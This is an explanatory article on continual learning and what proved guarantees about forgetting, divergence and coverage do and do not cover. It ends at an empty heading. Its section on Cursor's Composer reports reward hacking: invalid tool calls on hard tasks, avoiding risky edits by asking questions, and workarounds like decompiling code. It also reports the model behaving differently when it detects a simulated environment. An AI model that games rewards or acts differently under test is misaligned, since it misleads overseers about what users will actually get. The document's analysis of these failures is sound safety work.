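# Stability guarantees for systems that keep learning: forgetting, divergence and how to state a safety claim

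## Systems that keep learning, and what an update can undo

Continual learning means training one model on a sequence of data or tasks without retraining it from scratch each time. Engineers use it when a model's operating conditions keep changing and full retraining would cost too much or need data that nobody has kept. Any update that improves the model on new data can also break something it did correctly before, and a safety test run before the update covers only the old version. Researchers in machine learning and control theory have proved results about what updates can and cannot damage. Many of these results are narrower than they first appear, so anyone who relies on one in a safety claim needs to know exactly what it covers.

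*Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) studies models that predict maintenance needs in high-volume production at Bosch, the German engineering group, using data from 25 product configurations over five years. When a new configuration enters production, the model must learn from its data while still predicting well for earlier configurations, which stay in operation. The machines generate so much data that keeping all the old sensor readings and retraining on everything is often infeasible.

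### Weights, updates and tasks

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit's activity influences another's. The weights start as random numbers, and training adjusts them until the network responds usefully to its inputs. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an introduction for general readers, treats a snapshot of the weights as a record of what the model knows. Teaching the model something new therefore changes the same numbers that hold what it already knows.

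Training needs a loss, a number that is large when the model's output for an example is bad and small when it is good. The gradient of the loss gives a slope for each weight: how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. A gradient update moves every weight a short way down its slope:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\nabla f(w_{\text{old}}; z)$$

Here $w$ is all the model's weights, $z$ is the training example, $f$ is the loss and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. Stochastic gradient descent repeats this update with examples drawn at random. A short enough step lowers the loss on $z$, but the formula includes no other example, so nothing in it protects the model's output on the rest.

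Researchers usually study learning over time by dividing a model's experience into a sequence of $T$ tasks. Each task has its own distribution, the source of its examples. At Bosch, each product configuration could count as a task. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) analyses a learner that receives $n$ examples for each task and trains for a fixed number of steps, starting from the weights left by the previous task. If $w_i$ denotes the weights after training on task $i$, then $w_3$ and $w_7$ are different models, so test results for one may not hold for the other.

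### Retraining, continual learning, online learning and stored notes

In scheduled retraining, the developer periodically trains a new model from scratch on the old and new data together, tests it, and replaces the old model with it. Continual learning starts from the existing weights and trains on the new data, with few or no old examples. In online learning, the model updates as each new observation or small batch arrives, so there may be no pause for testing.

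The labels overlap in practice. A company that trains last year's language model further on recent feedback and releases the result as a new version has not started from scratch, and the model can forget during that training just as an online learner can. But updating less often gives the company a stop between training and release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Because of the freeze, users get the same weights that evaluators tested.

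A model that only looks up stored notes is a different case because its weights do not change. When a chatbot recalls a user's name, for example, it reads the name from a separate record. Product names can be misleading about this. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) presents a feature named dreaming as a way to build "self-improving agents". According to the feature's documentation, *Dreams*, a dream reads a store of notes together with 1 to 100 transcripts of past sessions and writes a new, tidier store. The original store does not change, so a developer who dislikes the new one can discard it.

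Google Research uses the same word, "sleep", for a change in the weights. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni, 2026) proposes a method for consolidating a language model's recent information into long-term memory. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, during a scheduled offline phase the model first moves what it picked up in use into its long-term weights, then trains on examples it has generated for itself, a stage the researchers call dreaming.

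Stored notes affect behaviour, so a safety claim about a system with a memory has to cover them. Theorems about weight updates do not apply to these notes. Harmful notes are also easier to fix because someone can delete them, whereas the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

### Forgetting, divergence and loss of plasticity

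Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of performance on earlier tasks caused by training on later ones. The Bosch model would show it if learning configuration 25 made it miss faults on configuration 3 that it used to catch. *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) lists forgetting among the main problems for current language models. Forgetting can also affect safety behaviour, because a language model's learned refusal of harmful requests is stored in the same weights as its other abilities.

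A learning system diverges when its weights, estimates or errors grow without limit as updates accumulate. This can happen even in a model with a single weight $w$ and the loss $w^2$. The slope is $2w$, so a learning rate of 0.1 multiplies the weight by 0.8 at each step, and the weight shrinks towards zero, where the loss is lowest. If only the learning rate changes, to 1.5, each step multiplies the weight by −2. A weight that starts at 1 then goes to −2, 4, −8 and so on, and exceeds a million after twenty steps.

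Loss of plasticity is a decline in a network's ability to learn new things after long training. Researchers have produced it in experiments with long task sequences. A maintenance model with this fault might still predict well for the first twenty configurations but learn the twenty-first far more slowly than a new network would. This can happen when some units come to output zero for every input. The gradient for the weights that feed such a unit is then also zero, so further training doesn't change them.

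Forgetting, loss of plasticity and divergence call for different checks. A test on old tasks will find forgetting, but a network that has lost its plasticity can pass that test indefinitely. Divergence may not show in tests on old tasks or in tests of new learning until the weights have grown large.

There is also a tension between keeping old abilities (stability) and learning new ones (plasticity), because tasks share weights. A small step helps both an old task and a new one when their gradients point in similar directions. If the gradients point in opposite directions, a step that helps the new task harms the old one, and a smaller step reduces the harm only by slowing the learning.

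Zheng and colleagues sort the usual remedies into three families. Replay methods keep old examples, or information about their gradients, and reuse them in later training. Regularisation methods typically add a penalty for changing weights that mattered to earlier tasks. Architecture-based methods expand or adapt the network, for instance by giving a new task its own weights so that training doesn't change the old ones. Low-rank adaptation, a popular technique for language models, also isolates weights by training a small set of extra weights on top of a fixed base model. Transformer describes it as adequate for small updates but inadequate for larger changes of skill.

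### Population forgetting

To prove anything about forgetting, one needs a definition that does not depend on a particular test set. The risk $R_i(w)$ is the average loss of a model with weights $w$ on new examples from the distribution of task $i$. Population forgetting is the expected rise in that risk between the end of training on task $i$ and the end of training on task $T$, averaged over the earlier tasks:

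$$F_T = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\big[R_i(w_T) - R_i(w_i)\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over the training examples the learner happened to receive and the random choices the algorithm made. $F_T$ therefore describes a training procedure rather than any single model it produces.

Suppose a model learns three tasks in order. Averaged over many runs, its error rate on task 1 rises from 4 percent just after training on that task to 10 percent at the end, while its error rate on task 2 falls from 6 percent to 5 percent. With the error rate as the loss, population forgetting is the average of the two changes, +6 and −1 percentage points, which is 2.5 points. Task 3 is left out because no training followed it.

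Practitioners more often report backward transfer, the average change in performance on earlier tasks between the time each was learned and the end of training. Zheng and colleagues present population forgetting as a generalisation of it. Backward transfer is measured on a test set, while population forgetting is defined over the whole data distribution and averages over the randomness in the data and the algorithm. The two usually have opposite signs, because a fall in accuracy makes backward transfer negative and forgetting positive. Nobody can observe $F_T$ directly, but one can estimate it from tests or prove an upper bound on it.

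The definition also leaves out anything that is not on the list of tasks. If refusing dangerous requests is not one of the tasks, a model can stop refusing them entirely while $F_T$ stays at zero.

### Four questions to ask of a guarantee

A formal guarantee is a proved statement that, under stated assumptions, a property holds for every case in a stated class, either with certainty or with a stated probability. To tell whether a sentence in a safety document is a formal guarantee, it helps to ask which property it concerns, for which data and updates, and with what probability.

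In the Bosch study, Feuerriegel found that continual learning methods lowered cost-related indicators by more than 40 percent relative to the alternatives. The property is maintenance cost, the data are the company's records, and the updates are for configurations that already exist. No probability has been proved for a 26th configuration. The result is a good reason to adopt the method and may well predict future savings, but it is a predictive metric, a score on a particular sample of data.

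Each question can be answered for the bounds of Zheng and colleagues. The bounds limit the average rise in risk on earlier tasks. The data are new examples from the same distributions as before, so the bounds don't cover unfamiliar kinds of input. The updates are steps of stochastic gradient descent under stated learning-rate schedules, for losses whose values and slopes change only at a limited rate as the weights change. The answer about probability is the least reassuring, because the bounds hold only in expectation. An average rise of one percentage point in the error rate could mean that 99 runs lose nothing and one run goes from 0% errors to 100%. An operator who will carry out only one run may want a stronger guarantee.

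Having all four answers is necessary but not sufficient. A bound can be vacuous, meaning true but too weak to exclude anything. For example, an upper limit of 250 percent on an error rate holds for every model. And if a system violates one of the theorem's assumptions, the theorem is still correct but doesn't apply to that system.

### The updater that does nothing

An update rule that leaves every weight unchanged learns nothing, yet no useful learning algorithm will ever have a better guarantee of retention. The rule is stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of zero, which the definition in Zheng and colleagues allows. All the models $w_1$ to $w_T$ are then identical, so every difference in the formula for $F_T$ is zero. Forgetting is therefore always exactly zero, for any data and any number of tasks, and the weights cannot diverge.

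A claim about a learning system therefore needs to include a measure of what the system gains as well as what it retains, such as the fall in risk on each new task, $R_i(w_{i-1}) - R_i(w_i)$, which is zero for the do-nothing updater. This measure helps readers interpret reports of "near-zero forgetting", because a developer can reduce forgetting as far as desired by increasing the penalty on weight changes, until the method becomes the do-nothing updater.

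An operator can choose not to update a system, and the disadvantages of that choice depend on how fast the system's surroundings change. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of a coding assistant whose training data ends in January. It has no information about software libraries released in March, and it repeats a mistake on a customer's code however often the customer corrects it.

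### How providers update models in late 2026

Most large language models run on fixed weights between releases. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that the weights and configuration behind a model ID, the name developers use to call a model, do not change, and that an updated version receives a new ID. Anthropic calls this a guarantee, but it is a valuable promise about the company's own conduct rather than a proof. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's developer page, describes snapshots that serve the same purpose.

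Anthropic warns that even when a model's weights are fixed, the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around it can change, occasionally with minor effects on behaviour. The weights can also change while the model's name stays the same. On 7 October 2026 OpenAI updated the snapshot behind the name "chat-latest", which points to the latest model available in ChatGPT. A test report should therefore record the exact version and the date.

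In January 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative judged that frontier models did not yet learn continually at scale. Some products, however, update their models much more often than major releases appear. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a coding model at the company Cursor that receives new weights trained on user feedback as often as every five hours. (Cursor's product has been called Grok Build since 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).) The start-up Trajectory sells a platform that automatically retrains customers' open models on feedback from their applications. According to Inc. Russia, its customers include Nvidia and the legal software company Harvey.

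Research goes further than the products. Google's sleep method kept the loss on earlier languages near zero as a model learned new languages one after another. However, Search Engine Journal notes that the experiments used open models of 1.7 and 8 billion weights, that no outside group has replicated them, and that Google has announced no deployment. In November, a group from six American universities reported that a model with 27 billion weights had edited some of its own weights without training. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) puts the best gain at 6.6 percentage points on mathematics problems the model had not seen, and found no independent replication. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate, and the experiment did not test how a long series of such edits affects older abilities.

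## Why better average performance does not show that nothing was lost

Reports on continual learning usually condense many test results into one or two averages. An average can stay level or rise while one ability collapses, because gains in other abilities offset the loss. A model can also fail for a while between two tests, or get worse for a small group of users, without much effect on the overall score. Even a theorem does not rule out such losses if it bounds only an average.

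### The accuracy matrix and backward transfer

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, introduced a way of recording results that later researchers still use. Each time the model finishes a task, the tester measures its accuracy on all $T$ tasks and writes the results as one row of a table, the accuracy matrix $R$. The entry $R_{i,j}$ is the accuracy on task $j$ just after the model finished training on task $i$. Two summary figures come from this table, average accuracy (ACC) and backward transfer (BWT):

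$$\text{ACC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} R_{T,j} \qquad\qquad \text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\big(R_{T,j} - R_{j,j}\big)$$

Average accuracy uses only the last row. Backward transfer compares the last row with the diagonal, which records each task's accuracy just after the model learned it.

Suppose a warehouse robot's vision model learns to detect hazards, then to read labels, then to sort parcels. Its accuracies, in percent, are as follows. (The dashes stand for tests on tasks the model has not learned yet, which neither formula needs here.)

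| After training on | Hazard detection | Label reading | Parcel sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard detection | 99 | – | – |
| Label reading | 96 | 85 | – |
| Parcel sorting | 90 | 94 | 94 |

The model used to miss 1 hazard in 100 and now misses 10, but neither backward transfer nor average accuracy shows this loss. Hazard detection lost 9 points and label reading gained 9, so backward transfer is (−9 + 9)/2 = 0. Average accuracy over the tasks learned so far rose from 90.5 percent after the second task to 92.7 percent after the third.

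Backward transfer gives a point of accuracy the same weight on every task. A weighted average would be an improvement, but someone would have to decide how many misread labels are as bad as one missed hazard. It is simpler to publish the whole matrix and set a minimum for each task that matters. With a minimum of 98 percent for hazard detection, the robot's model would already have failed after the second task.

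Published values of backward transfer are not always comparable either. *FreeMOCA* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious code, averages the changes measured after every later stage of training, not only the last. On the robot's matrix, that formula includes the earlier fall from 99 to 96 and gives (−3 − 9 + 9)/3 = −1. *FreeMOCA* also reports a variant that counts only improvements and so ignores forgetting.

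A model can have zero backward transfer and still perform poorly, like the updater that does nothing. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained several methods on 20 tasks, each made of handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. When they gave each task its own small network, backward transfer was zero because no network changed after training on its task, but average accuracy was only 56 percent. Their own method reached 86 percent with a backward transfer of +5 points.

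### The stability gap

The accuracy matrix has one row per finished task, so it does not show what happens while the model is learning the next one. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato pointed out that testing more often would add rows. In *Continual Evaluation for Lifelong Learning*, De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) tested after every update. They found that accuracy on old tasks collapsed soon after each switch to a new task and then partly recovered. They named this pattern the stability gap and suggested that researchers had missed it because they tested only at the end of each task.

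Their main experiments used replay, which mixes a small store of old examples into the training batches for the new task. In one, a network learned 100 classes of images in 20 tasks of five classes each. The researchers ran it five times with different random seeds and tested on 1,000 images per task. They chose the settings that gave the best average accuracy, so poor tuning does not explain the result.

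To measure the damage they proposed an average minimum accuracy, min-ACC. Suppose the model is now on task $k$, and let $m_i$ be its lowest accuracy on old task $i$ at any test since it learned that task. Then min-ACC is the average of these minima:

$$\text{min-ACC} = \frac{m_1 + m_2 + \dots + m_{k-1}}{k-1}$$

Worst-case accuracy, WC-ACC, combines this figure with the accuracy on the newest task, giving each task equal weight. Windowed forgetting is the largest fall in accuracy within a set number of consecutive tests. It can be computed without knowing where one task ends and the next begins, so it suits systems whose data arrive as a continuous stream.

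At the end of the 20 tasks, average accuracy was 32.9 percent. Min-ACC was 0.5 percent, which is worse than guessing at random among the 100 classes. Worst-case accuracy was 4.1 percent, nearly all of it from the newest task. The largest fall in a task's accuracy within ten updates averaged 56.6 points across the tasks. Taking the lowest of thousands of noisy measurements exaggerates a fall somewhat, but with 1,000 test images the noise is a few points, far too little to explain a drop to almost nothing. Testing every 1,000 updates instead of after each one raised min-ACC from 0.5 to 3.6 percent, because the less frequent tests missed the lowest accuracies.

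The gap also grew faster than the standard metric, final average accuracy, fell when new tasks differed more from old ones. De Lange and colleagues trained a network on three tasks of rotated digits and varied the angle between them. When they increased the angle from 10 to 80 degrees, final average accuracy fell by 6.6 points, while min-ACC fell by 25.1 points, from 94.3 to 69.2 percent.

The researchers attribute these gaps to the gradients. By the end of a task, the model has settled near a low point of that task's loss, where the slope is close to zero. When the next task begins, the replayed old examples contribute almost nothing to the first updates, so the new examples determine the direction. The old task's gradient becomes large enough to repair the old ability only after these updates have damaged it. On this account, replay works partly by having the model relearn what it has just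 lost. Penalties on weight changes have a similar weakness, because a penalty on the squared distance from the old weights has zero slope at the old weights. The researchers found gaps with two penalty methods and with Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method, which is meant to block any update that would raise the loss on stored examples.

Łapacz, Marczak and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning*, tested whether the drop comes from the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into a choice of class. They left the training unchanged but at test time replaced this layer with a rule that picks the class whose average features are closest to the image's. In an experiment that split 100 image classes into five tasks, this shrank the relative drop from 54 to 14 percent. That version calculated the averages from all past training data, which a real system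 may not have. With only 2,000 stored examples, the drop was 24 percent. Most of the gap in these image classifiers therefore seems to come from the last layer, though the remainder is too large to ignore.

Keeping all the old data does not remove the gap. In *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026) studied agents that learn by trial and error to balance a pole in simulation. The tasks differed only in how the simulator encoded the sensor readings. Every agent kept practising all earlier tasks in equal shares, and the researchers repeated each experiment with 50 random seeds. With all four learning algorithms, performance on old tasks still dropped sharply after at least one task switch, then partly or fully recovered.

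One possible cause is momentum, a feature of common optimisers that carries part of each step's direction into the next. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025) found the gap most evident with such optimisers, and resetting the momentum at a task switch often reduced it. But Pusch and colleagues saw the drop both with and without a reset, so momentum cannot be the whole cause in their setting. They also tested weights on the straight line between the models from before and after a task. For two of the four algorithms, performance on the first task stayed high along the whole line, although it dipped deeply along the path that training took.

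Language models show the pattern too. In *Efficient Continual Pre-training by Mitigating the Stability Gap* (2024), models of various sizes trained further on medical text got worse at medical tasks before improving. The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) still describes the gap in language models as "theoretically underexplained". Two methods have reduced it in experiments, but neither comes with a proved limit on the depth of the drop. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports a much smaller drop than with an abrupt switch of task, and the optimiser in *STABLE* (2026) pulls the weights back more strongly just after a switch.

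How much the gap matters depends on which weights users receive. If a developer freezes and tests a model before releasing it, users get weights from the middle of the dip only if training stops there, and a test on old tasks should reveal that. In online learning, every intermediate version is deployed. De Lange and colleagues add that an attacker who controls the data stream might deliberately cause a sudden shift to make the model fail at a chosen moment.

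### What a finite test supports

A test at the right moment still examines only a sample of cases. Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, limits how far the result is likely to be from the truth. Let $p$ be the model's true accuracy and $\hat p$ its accuracy on $n$ independent test examples. For any margin $t$,

$$\Pr\big(\hat p - p \ge t\big) \le e^{-2nt^2}$$

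Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for $t$ gives $t = \sqrt{\ln 20/(2n)}$. With $n = 1{,}000$, this is 0.0387. A tester who subtracts 3.9 points from the measured accuracy can say with 95 percent confidence that the true accuracy is at least the resulting figure. The confidence level describes the procedure. If many testers each drew a fresh sample and did the same subtraction, at most 5 percent would get a figure above the true accuracy.

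If the robot's hazard detector scores 99 percent on 1,000 independent hazards, the inequality supports a claim of at least 95.1 percent. The true rate of missed hazards could be almost 5 percent, about five times the measured rate. Because $n$ is under a square root, halving the margin takes four times as many examples. A margin of 1 point takes about 15,000 examples, and a margin of 0.1 points takes about 1.5 million.

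Hoeffding's inequality is cautious near 100 percent because it does not use the fact that very high accuracies vary less from sample to sample. An exact calculation with the binomial distribution supports 98.3 percent for the same test result. For rare cases, even the exact calculation supports a much weaker claim. If only 10 of the 1,000 test scenes show a person lying on the floor and the model gets all 10 right, Hoeffding's inequality supports a claim of 61 percent for such scenes and the exact calculation 74 percent.

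Both calculations require independent examples, and 1,000 frames from ten videos are closer to ten independent examples than to 1,000. The examples must also come from the same distribution as the cases the model will handle in use, and the developer must not have used them to train or select the model. The result no longer applies after the next update, unless someone has also proved that a whole region of weights, including the new ones, meets the specification. Developers can test each update afresh, but every test adds another chance of error.

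### Cursor's Composer

Cursor's coding model, Composer, is a commercial example of these limits. In March 2026 Jackson and colleagues described the five-hour cycle by which Cursor updated it. The company collected billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from users' sessions with the current version and converted the users' responses into rewards. It then adjusted all the model's weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. Cursor ran regression tests, which check that an update has not broken existing abilities, and released the new version only if they showed no significant regression. The tests included the company's own benchmark, CursorBench.

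The cycle was fast because training works best on data from the version of the model being trained. In a slow cycle, each update would use data from a version several steps behind. Using real sessions also avoids having to simulate users, which Jackson and colleagues consider harder than simulating a computer.

Cursor reported three results from A/B tests, in which some users get the old version and others the new one. The model's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28 percent more often, users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3 percent. These results are better evidence than a benchmark score in one respect, because they come from real users doing real work. If Cursor assigned users at random, they are also good evidence that the update caused the changes.

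But Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes, margins of error or results for separate groups of users, so outsiders cannot tell how certain the gains are or who shared in them. Suppose 80 percent of edits survived before, and the 2.28 percent gain is relative to that figure. The same overall gain would result if survival rose to 82.25 percent in 99 percent of sessions and fell to 40 percent in the other 1 percent, which might be the sessions in which people edit payment systems.

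The figures also depend on what users notice. If nobody finds the security flaw in an edit, the edit stays in the code and counts as a success. "No significant regression" on the regression tests could mean a drop of less than half a point or of less than five, depending on the size of the tests and the threshold. Jackson and colleagues state neither.

Cursor found that its model, Composer, had learned to exploit the reward, a problem known as reward hacking. Composer acts on a user's computer by issuing tool calls, which are commands to read a file or run a program. Training originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to avoid the low reward by issuing an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

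In the other case, part of Composer's reward depended on the quality of the code it wrote, and it received no penalty for code it did not write. It began to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. According to Jackson and colleagues, the share of responses with an edit would have fallen steeply if the team had not caught the change through monitoring and altered the reward.

A model can raise its average by avoiding risky tasks. If its edits survive 90 percent of the time on 80 easy tasks and 40 percent of the time on 20 risky ones, the overall survival rate is 80 percent. If the model stops attempting the risky tasks, the survival rate per edit rises to 90 percent, although users get less done.

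Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk in live training but also more likely to be caught, because real users complain when a model does not help them, and their complaints serve as bug reports. This is plausible for failures that users can see, such as endless questions from the model. The argument is much weaker for code that works today and fails in six months, or for the slow loss of an ability that few sessions need.

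The company's later statements suggest that the problem persists. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes new workarounds that the model found while training on artificial tasks, in which it had to rebuild a feature deleted from a program. In one case it recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and in another it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor found both with automated monitoring tools. The announcement does not mention the five-hour cycle.

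In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead Federico Cassano says that the model can sometimes detect whether it is running in a simulated or a real environment, and behaves differently in each. A pre-release regression test in a simulated environment may therefore measure behaviour that users never see.

### Regret bounds

A theorem has no sampling error, but it can still concern only an average. An important example comes from the theory of online learning, in which a learner makes one choice per round and then sees the outcome. Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed choice in hindsight:

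$$\text{Regret}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(a_t) \;-\; \min_{a}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(a)$$

Here $a_t$ is the learner's choice in round $t$ and $\ell_t$ is the loss for that round. Many algorithms have regret that provably grows no faster than a constant times $\sqrt{T}$, whatever the data, so their average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

Suppose the robot's detector handles 10,000 images, 10 of which show a hazard, and a theorem limits its regret to 100 mistakes, which is $\sqrt{10{,}000}$ and a typical size for such a bound. Suppose also that some fixed rule would have made no mistakes. The theorem then allows the detector up to 100 mistakes. A detector that always answers "no hazard" would miss all 10 hazards, but because those would be its only mistakes, it would satisfy the bound and be 99.9 percent accurate.

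Regret measures only how many more mistakes a learner makes than the best fixed rule, so a learner can have low regret and still make many mistakes if that rule is poor. If the best fixed rule makes 500 mistakes, a learner with a regret of 100 makes 600.

One remedy is to bound the regret separately for each group of rounds that matters. If the same square-root formula applied to the 10 hazardous rounds alone, it would allow about three mistakes. However, Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth (2025), in *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction*, note that algorithms with this property only work when the groups a case belongs to are known before the prediction is made. This is possible for a group such as "images taken at night" but not for "images that contain a hazard", because whether an image contains a hazard is what the detector has to predict.

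### The long-run coverage theorem

Some systems predict a range of answers, called a prediction set, instead of a single answer, for example a stopping distance between 3.1 and 3.9 metres. Coverage is the share of rounds in which the true answer falls inside the range, and miscoverage is the remaining share. Conformal prediction is a family of methods that set the width of the range from the model's past errors. The usual guarantee requires exchangeable data, meaning that the order of the cases makes no statistical difference. A system that keeps learning in a changing environment breaks this assumption.

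Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, found a way to do without it. Their method keeps a working error level $\alpha_t$, which determines how wide the next set will be, and adjusts it after every round:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

The target miscoverage is $\alpha$, the step size is $\gamma$, and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the true answer fell outside the set and 0 if it fell inside. A miss lowers $\alpha_t$, which makes the next set wider. A hit raises it a little, which makes the next set narrower. Gibbs and Candès proved that for every number of rounds $T$,

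$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max\{\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1\}+\gamma}{T\gamma}$$

The proof is short. If $\alpha_t$ drops below zero, the method outputs a set that contains every possible answer, so it cannot miss and $\alpha_t$ must rise. If $\alpha_t$ goes above one, the set is empty, so the method must miss and $\alpha_t$ must fall. The working level $\alpha_t$ therefore stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. Each miss or hit moves it by a known amount, and a large surplus of either would push it out of this interval, so the surplus is limited.

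Gibbs and Candès used a step size of 0.005 in their experiments. With that step size and a target and starting value of 0.1, the right-hand side is $(0.9 + 0.005)/(0.005\,T) = 181/T$. At $T = 10{,}000$ the average miscoverage is within 1.8 percentage points of the target, so the number of misses is between 819 and 1,181. The bound is weak for short runs. At 500 rounds it is 36 percentage points, and for about the first 200 rounds it allows even a method that misses every time.

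In the same 10,000 rounds, 10 hazardous cases are 0.1 percent of the total. Covering all of them instead of none would change average coverage by only 0.1 percentage points, far less than the 1.8-point deviation the theorem allows. The misses can also be consecutive. Ten in a row lower $\alpha_t$ from 0.1 only to 0.055, which may not widen the sets enough to matter. Starting from 0.1, the theorem guarantees that the next set will cover the true answer only after 23 consecutive misses, and by then a brief emergency may be over.

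A method can also achieve long-run coverage of exactly 90 percent without using the data, by repeatedly outputting every possible answer nine times and then an empty set once. Ramalingam and colleagues therefore study stricter requirements, under which coverage must be right within each group of cases and at each level of the threshold that sets the width. For coverage within groups, they prove a bound on the total error over $T$ rounds that is on the order of $\sqrt{T}$. With 10,000 rounds that is on the order of 100 misses, so the bound guarantees nothing for a group of 10 cases. In their experiments the relevant quantity grew much more slowly, and they conjecture, but do not prove, that a far better bound holds when each case is either in a group or out of it.

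Enforcing the long-run average too tightly can even make individual predictions worse. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, examined this for steady data. With a constant step size, the threshold moves after every observation, so coverage at any given moment keeps fluctuating and never settles at the target. By chance alone, a perfectly calibrated method with a 10 percent error rate will typically be about 300 misses above or below its expected total after a million rounds, but the bound for adaptive conformal inference is still 181. To stay within that bound, adaptive conformal inference has to depart from the correct sets repeatedly.

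Gui and colleagues proved that if the permitted deviation in the number of misses grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{T}$, one method can respect that limit on every sequence of data and still match ordinary conformal prediction on steady data, up to a constant factor. Under any tighter limit, no method can do both.

Defenders of these theorems can fairly reply that the theorems need almost no assumptions about the data. Hoeffding's inequality fails if the test examples are not independent or the world changes after the test. Gibbs and Candès's theorem holds for drifting data, data chosen by an adversary, and a prediction model that is retrained every night. It does require that the true answer arrive after each round and that the method be allowed to output a set containing every possible answer. In their test on stock prices, the version with a fixed error level lost coverage badly for the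 mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive version's coverage stayed close to 90 percent, measured over windows of 500 trading days.

Few guarantees for learning systems are this general, and this one is useful whenever the total number of errors matters. A company that sends every miss to a human reviewer, for example, can plan for at most 1,181 reviews in 10,000 rounds. But the guarantee holds for every possible sequence, including one in which all the hazards fall among the misses. Promising good coverage at a particular moment requires an assumption about the data. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), for instance, gives bounds for short periods, but reading them as statements about coverage requires assuming that the chance of a hit changes smoothly with the working error level.

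## Proved bounds on forgetting and the assumptions they need

Theorems about forgetting bound how much the loss can rise again on tasks the model has already learned. They assume much more than the long-run coverage theorem does, usually a specific kind of model, a specific relation between the tasks and a specific training method. The simplest case can be worked out by hand.

### Two tasks and the angle between them

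A linear model multiplies each number in its input $x$ by a weight and adds up the results, so its prediction is $x \cdot w$, where $w$ is the vector of weights. Suppose there are two tasks with one example each, and some weights $w^*$ fit both examples exactly. The inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ both have length 1, and the angle between them is $\theta$. They are identical when $\theta$ is 0 degrees, and when it is 90 degrees, moving the weights in the direction of one input doesn't change the prediction for the other. The learner starts with all weights at zero, trains on task one until the loss is zero, then does the same on task two without seeing task one again.

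With a single example, the gradient always points along the input, so training can only add a multiple of that input. It stops at

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + (y - x \cdot w_{\text{old}})\,x$$

Choose coordinates so that $x_1 = (1, 0)$, $x_2 = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ and $w^* = (a, 1)$. The 1 is the part of the solution orthogonal to the first input, and task one gives no information about it. After task one the weights are therefore $(a, 0)$. On task two the model predicts $a\cos\theta$ when the right answer is $a\cos\theta + \sin\theta$, so it falls short by $\sin\theta$. Training adds $\sin\theta$ times $x_2$, which gives $(a + \sin\theta\cos\theta,\ \sin^2\theta)$. The prediction for task one is the first coordinate, which is now wrong by $\sin\theta\cos\theta$. The squared loss that has returned on task one is

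$$\sin^2\theta\,\cos^2\theta$$

This is 0 at 0 degrees, 0.1875 at 30, 0.25 at 45, and 0 at 90. The factor $\sin\theta$ is the size of the correction that task two requires, and $\cos\theta$ is the share of that correction that falls on task one. The value is near 0 when the tasks are nearly identical, because task two needs almost no correction, and when they are nearly unrelated, because almost none of the correction falls on task one. In between, the correction is large and much of it falls on task one.

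The worst angle changes if training keeps alternating between the two tasks, because each further fit multiplies the remaining distance to $w^*$ by $\cos\theta$. At 45 degrees, the loss on task one is below one millionth after ten rounds. At 13 degrees, the loss starts much lower than it does at 45 degrees, at 0.048, but falls only to 0.019 over the same ten rounds.

Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, proved the general version of this result for two tasks with many examples each. An earlier analysis had concluded that more similar tasks carry a higher risk of forgetting, even after a single pass. Evron and colleagues trace that conclusion to an upper bound that was valid but too loose to show when forgetting is worst.

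### The order of the tasks

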